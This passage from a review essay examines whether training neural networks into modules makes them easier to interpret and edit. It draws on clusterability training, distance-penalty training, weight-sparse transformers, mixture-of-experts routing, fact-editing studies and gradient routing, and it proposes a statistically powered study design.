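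But each of those modules would still contain 4,590 neurons, and the score doesn't measure whether a person could understand them. A network can even score very high without its modules doing different jobs, as Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks showed. The score can also be low when a network's jobs are separated along directions that combine neurons, and such a network might be easy to take apart once someone finds those directions.

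### Training networks to be clusterable

The most direct way to test the claim is to raise a network's modularity and see what else changes. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) did this in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* by adding a term to the training loss that penalised connections between modules. They reported that the modules learned smaller, disjoint circuits for the ten image classes of CIFAR-10.

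A longer paper followed. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, defined the clusterability of a layer's weight matrix *W* as the share of squared weight that lies inside modules:

*C* = Σ<sub>same module</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>*² / Σ<sub>all pairs</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>*².

Squaring gives large weights more influence. In a layer with weights of 3 and 3 inside modules and 1 and −1 between them, *C* is 18/20 = 0.9, while the share of absolute weight inside modules is only 6/8 = 0.75. With *k* equal modules and no structure, *C* is about 1/*k*. Unlike *Q*, *C* does not subtract this chance share, so its values can't be compared across different numbers of modules.

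Spectral clustering split an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 into two modules with *C* = 0.6, against a chance level of 0.5. About 40% of the squared weight therefore ran between the modules.

To train for modularity, Golechha and colleagues minimised

loss = prediction error − λ*C*,

where λ sets how much clusterability counts. They did not search for modules first. They cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, and training then fitted the weights to the blocks. Starting from blocks that a clustering algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage.

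The score rises quickly under this pressure. These are the results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two passes through the fine-tuning data:

| Modules | Chance (1/*k*) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was at about chance for every division except the one into two. If the score leaves out some neurons' outgoing weights, rescaling those neurons can raise *C* without changing what the network computes, so part of a rise like this could be an artefact of scaling. Filan and colleagues' normalisation rule prevents this.

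### Smaller circuits, but no more specialisation

Golechha and colleagues compared circuits in two CIFAR-10 networks, one with four modules and one ordinary. For each image class, they removed the connections that did not contribute and counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network's circuits were on average 61.25% larger than the modular network's.

Some of this difference may come from having fewer weights rather than from modularity. The clustered layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs, so 1,024 of its 4,096 weights lie inside the four modules and 3,072 run between them. Removing all 3,072 would shrink the whole network, which has about 267,000 weights, by only 1.1%. That loss could explain the entire gap if a typical circuit contains about 5,000 weights, but it is far too small to do so if a circuit contains tens of thousands. The right comparison would be a network that had lost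 3,072 weights at scattered positions.

The evidence for specialisation came from switching modules on and off. In the CIFAR-10 network, for instance, module 0 alone was enough to recognise ships, and module 1 alone was enough for trucks. Module 3 was both necessary and sufficient for deer. Some blocks of neurons in an ordinary network will also matter more for deer than others do, so these results alone don't show that the clustered network was more specialised. A later revision of the paper concluded that the clustered models were no more specialised by task, and the claim that modularity aids interpretability was narrowed to the finding that their circuits were smaller.

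The results for GPT-2 small suggest why specialisation might not follow. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it with four modules per layer and tested each module alone on examples that the full model got right. The main text describes the results as the number of modules an example needs, but the appendix defines the count as the number of modules that fail when left on alone. By that definition, a count of one means that any of the other three can produce the right answer by itself. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model, but on only about 1% in the modular one. If the appendix is right, training made the modules more interchangeable, which is nearly the opposite of specialisation. Another possibility is that attention produces many of these answers with little help from the MLPs.

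In another experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. It solved the task completely with every part fully clusterable. The pattern in its embeddings closely resembled the one known from ordinary networks, so it had apparently learned the same algorithm. Modularity shortened the search for a circuit, but an interpreter would still have had to work out the same trigonometric method.

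### Brain-inspired modular training

Clusterability training fixes the modules in advance. An earlier method lets them form by making long connections expensive, as they are in a brain. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and added to the loss

λ Σ *d<sub>ij</sub>* |*w<sub>ij</sub>*|,

where *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between neurons *i* and *j*. A weight of 0.5 costs 0.5 over a distance of 1 and 1.5 over a distance of 3. Every few hundred steps, the method also swaps pairs of neurons within a layer if that shortens the connections. With all distances equal, the penalty reduces to the ordinary L1 penalty, which makes a network sparse without favouring any particular layout.

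The networks are very easy to interpret when the task has separate parts. For two formulas with no variables in common, the network split into two unconnected halves, one per formula. Performance usually fell only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits, for example, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about tenfold.

Structurally separate modules did not always have separate functions. A network trained to add modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, with every module contributing to every answer.

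They judged interpretability mostly by eye. On a small regression task, the connection diagram for their full method showed two clear modules, while the one for L1 alone was sparse but not modular. They also compared networks at equal sparsity by deleting each network's smallest parameters and measuring the error at each size. Networks trained with the distance penalty had lower error than those trained with L1 alone, so the penalty had a benefit beyond sparsity. That benefit was accuracy after pruning, though, and nobody tested whether people understood the networks better.

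### How much of the gain comes from sparsity

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) came closer to such a test. Nainani trained five networks on handwritten digits, one for each combination of penalties. An automatic method then searched each network for the circuits, or sets of neurons, that detect circles (as in an 8 but not a 3) and straight lines (as in a 4 but not a 9). The error is the average difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, so lower is better.

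| Training | Error, circles | Error, lines | Connections present in the circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| L1, distance and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

Nainani concludes that modular training improves circuit discovery, but the L1 penalty alone produces 86% of the total reduction in error for circles and 99% for lines. The reduction itself may overstate the benefit, because L1 shrinks the weights and probably the outputs, which would make any difference between outputs smaller.

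The last column is also weaker evidence about modularity than it seems, because the search keeps a fixed number of top neurons per layer. The number of connections among them therefore depends mainly on how sparse the whole network is. In the network without a penalty, the figure was 13.7% for both tasks, as expected if the search had fixed the size. Search times differed by only about 2%.

Nainani compared training methods using one network for each, and did not calculate a modularity score for any of them. The published margins of error reflect which images Nainani sampled, not variation between training runs.

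Nainani also raises the risk that forcing a network into modules could make each neuron respond to more unrelated things. This risk is relevant to a theoretical argument by Golechha and colleagues. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its size, so dividing the layer greatly reduces the number of places a feature could be. If a whole layer has room for e<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3,000 such directions, four separate quarters have room for only 4e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 30. That shortens the search for features, but a network that needs 300 of them would have to crowd them together or do without some.

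### Modules in game-playing agents

The two explanations are easier to separate in the agents that Soligo and colleagues trained to move around a grid. They turned the distance penalty and the swapping of neurons on and off at many penalty strengths, then compared networks with similar success rates. Both the distance penalty and the swapping isolated the modules more than sparsity did. This extra isolation shrank as the penalty grew stronger, perhaps because a very sparse network has few connections left to join its parts. Only the distance penalty improved the match between modules in the weights and groups of neurons with correlated activity.

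The modules in these agents were also useful for editing the agents' behavior. Setting every parameter in one module to −50, which in effect disables it, cut movement along that module's axis by 83% in one network and 95% in another. In the two obstacle-avoiding games, disabling a module lowered the overall success rate without raising the share of moves that ended in failure. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters instead made the agent move along the axis in the wrong direction. In one network, the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves went from 37:1 to 1:103.

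At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games and by 0.8% in a third. The networks had also lost about 90% or more of their parameters, so an ordinary network that performs equally well would be a fairer comparison than the original.

An experiment with the video game Pong suggests that sparsity can make a network easier to interpret and edit even when the network doesn't divide into modules. The paddle moves along one axis, and the trained network had only one module, but it was sparse enough for the researchers to see a strong connection from the opponent's position. The agent was relying on the opponent's habit of following the ball and would have struggled against a different opponent. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent with little loss of skill. Others had already found this flaw in Pong agents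 by another method.

### Small circuits without modules

Language models provide the clearest case of sparsity without pressure towards modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The method contains no term for distance or clusters.

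One study tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance while every other part of the model stayed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. This comparison holds ability constant, as the claim about modularity requires, but it varies sparsity, not modularity.

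The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records which kind, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. This circuit is readable, but it is not an isolated module, because its four main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network and the circuit uses only nine of them.

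Gao and colleagues also used their explanation of how a model works to predict a mistake. The model tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did fail on longer lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. Correct predictions like this are stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, and a study of modularity could count how many predictions succeed.

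*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports similar gains at the smallest scale.

This 2026 paper found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

The small circuits may not describe what the models really do. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. Pruning can find a small set of parts that can do a task even if the intact model does it differently. The same objection applies to the smaller circuits in Golechha and colleagues' modular networks.

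Sparse training is also very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Modules with many unrelated jobs

Mixture-of-experts language models offer a test of the opposite case, in which the modules are certain to exist. Each layer contains several networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Experts in the same layer have no direct connections to one another, so researchers don't need an algorithm to find the boundaries.

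If clear boundaries made a network easy to interpret, each expert should have a recognisable subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in *RouterInterp* on the models gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

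An expert with one subject would have all 20 features in a single group. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Assigning features to 50 equal groups at random would give

50 × [1 − (49/50)<sup>20</sup>] ≈ 16.6,

so the experts are more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. One responded both to preprocessor directives in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

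Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Training also pushes the router to use all experts about equally, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts. The rarity of interference could also explain why unrelated subjects would share any other module with limited space, including one that forms without being designed.

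Explanations of an expert work better when they list several subjects instead of one. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model a description of each expert and asked it to predict which passages would activate that expert. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of active passages found. Their descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of common tokens. Always predicting "active" would score 0.26. The descriptions therefore still leave much of the routing unexplained.

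These results show that a module can have a perfectly clear boundary and still need a long list to describe it. However, they cover only when an expert becomes active, not what it computes, and an expert might apply one operation to both C code and spices.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The argument that modules make editing easier depends on the assumption that an editor who knows where a network stores something also knows where to change it. Research on facts stored in language models casts doubt on this.

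Causal tracing is a common method of locating a fact in a model. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", adds noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Paris", that layer seems to carry the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared these results with how well edits worked at each layer. Causal tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer for replacing one fact with another. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

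The mismatch makes sense in a transformer because every layer adds to a shared residual stream. If layer 5 adds 3 units in favour of "Paris", an editor can leave it alone and change layer 10 to add 4 units in favour of "Rome" for the same prompt. The answer changes even though layer 10 never held the original fact. Tracing identifies the layers that information passes through in normal use, but an edit can work at any layer that can override that information.

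A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a behaviour is located in the network, a question that *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines. If changing a module's weights changes a behaviour, the module influences that behaviour, but other parts of the network may influence it just as much. To support a claim about modules, researchers should make equally careful edits to random groups of the same size in the same layers.

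Where a network produces a behaviour matters more for removing the behaviour than for replacing it. To remove a skill, an editor has to disable whatever produces it, because overriding the output may leave the skill intact. Ablation tests on modules are therefore more relevant to removing behaviours than to replacing them. Even then, the module need not have a single function. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues (2026), who switched a model's safety refusals on and off by ablating a small set of experts. Those experts probably have many other functions, so ablating them could affect other behaviours.

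### Putting a skill where an editor can find it

Developers can decide before training where a model will learn a skill, instead of searching for it afterward. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by masking gradients, the values that determine how each weight changes. A developer might reserve 100 neurons for virology and update only those neurons' weights when training on texts about virology. Deleting the neurons after training should then remove much of the skill.

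Reserving neurons for a skill requires someone to choose both the parameters and the data in advance, as Soligo and colleagues point out. It cannot reveal an unexpected skill, and it doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained. It also doesn't need a modularity score. Other texts may still shape the connections between the reserved neurons and the rest of the network, so those connections can be strong, and the model could be easy to edit despite a low *Q*. Removing the skill depends on the rest of the network not having learned it too.

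### What redundancy means for edits

The score does not measure whether a network has redundant copies of a skill. For example, deleting any one neuron from the community that makes Llama choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an" changes almost nothing. If *m* parts can each produce a behaviour alone, an editor has to disable all *m* to remove it.

Whole modules can be redundant too, and two of the training methods seem to have had opposite effects on this redundancy. In the modular GPT-2, three of the four modules could often produce the right answer alone, so deleting one would seldom remove an ability. In Liu and colleagues' network for modular addition, deleting any one of three modules ruined most answers. An editor would therefore need to treat the two networks differently, even though both had clearly separated modules.

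Finding a whole community helps an editor remove the copies together, but it can also make the edit too broad. In Wang's test on GPT-2 small, removing the whole induction community disrupted copying more than removing only its five induction heads, but did more than five times as much harm to predictions on ordinary text. A fair comparison between modular and ordinary networks would therefore remove the same share of the target behaviour from each, then measure the damage to everything else.

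### A test across many networks

No published study appears to have measured a modularity score in many networks and checked whether it predicts how easy they are to interpret or how successfully they can be edited. Nainani's comparison comes closest, but it covers only five networks and doesn't measure their modularity. A sample of five is too small to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.96.

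A proper test would need networks that differ in modularity but in little else. Sparsity is the main difficulty because penalties that produce modules also remove connections. One solution is to train pairs of networks that are equally sparse but have different patterns of permitted weights. In a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the modular network could have 1,024 weights inside four blocks. The other would have 1,024 weights scattered across the layer, with each input and output still having 16 connections. Intermediate networks could have some connections inside blocks and the rest scattered.

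The study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the tasks, the score and the outcomes, and publish the plan before training the networks.
2. Train networks across the whole range from scattered to modular, each from its own random seed. Match them for size and number of nonzero weights, and compare them at equal accuracy.
3. Calculate the modularity score with the same search for every network, and subtract the average score of its randomised copies.
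4. Measure the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed performance on each task, and confirm by ablation that the intact network uses it.
5. Have people or a language model write explanations without knowing the scores. Test how well others can use those explanations to predict what the network does on new inputs and after ablations.
6. Edit each network until a chosen behaviour has changed by a fixed amount, using the same effort each time, and measure the harm to other behaviours.
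7. Calculate the correlation between the score and each outcome, adjusting for any remaining differences in accuracy, sparsity and size.

The number of networks depends on how strong a relationship the researchers want to be able to detect. For a true correlation *r*, a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success needs about

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*)]² + 3

networks, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For *r* = 0.5, artanh(*r*) is 0.549, which gives about 29. Each variable in the adjustment adds about one network. Testing three outcomes also calls for a stricter threshold, here 5% divided by three, so that one of them does not pass by luck.

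| True correlation | One outcome | One outcome, adjusted for three variables | Three outcomes, adjusted for three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 32 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 88 | 116 |

These figures assume that the modularity scores vary widely. If the scores had only half that spread, a correlation of 0.5 would fall to about 0.28, and the researchers would need about 100 networks to detect it with one outcome and no adjustment. Ordinary networks trained from different seeds may well have similar scores, which is a good reason to vary modularity on purpose.

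Testing more tasks on each network makes the measurements more precise, but it does not increase the number of networks. Several checkpoints from one training run do not count as separate networks either, because they share most of their history. Researchers can train 85 small image classifiers or one-layer transformers with little compute, but training 85 large language models for this purpose is not realistic. They could instead fine-tune copies of one large model towards different levels of modularity, as Golechha and colleagues did with Pythia-70m, but the results would apply only to variations on that model.
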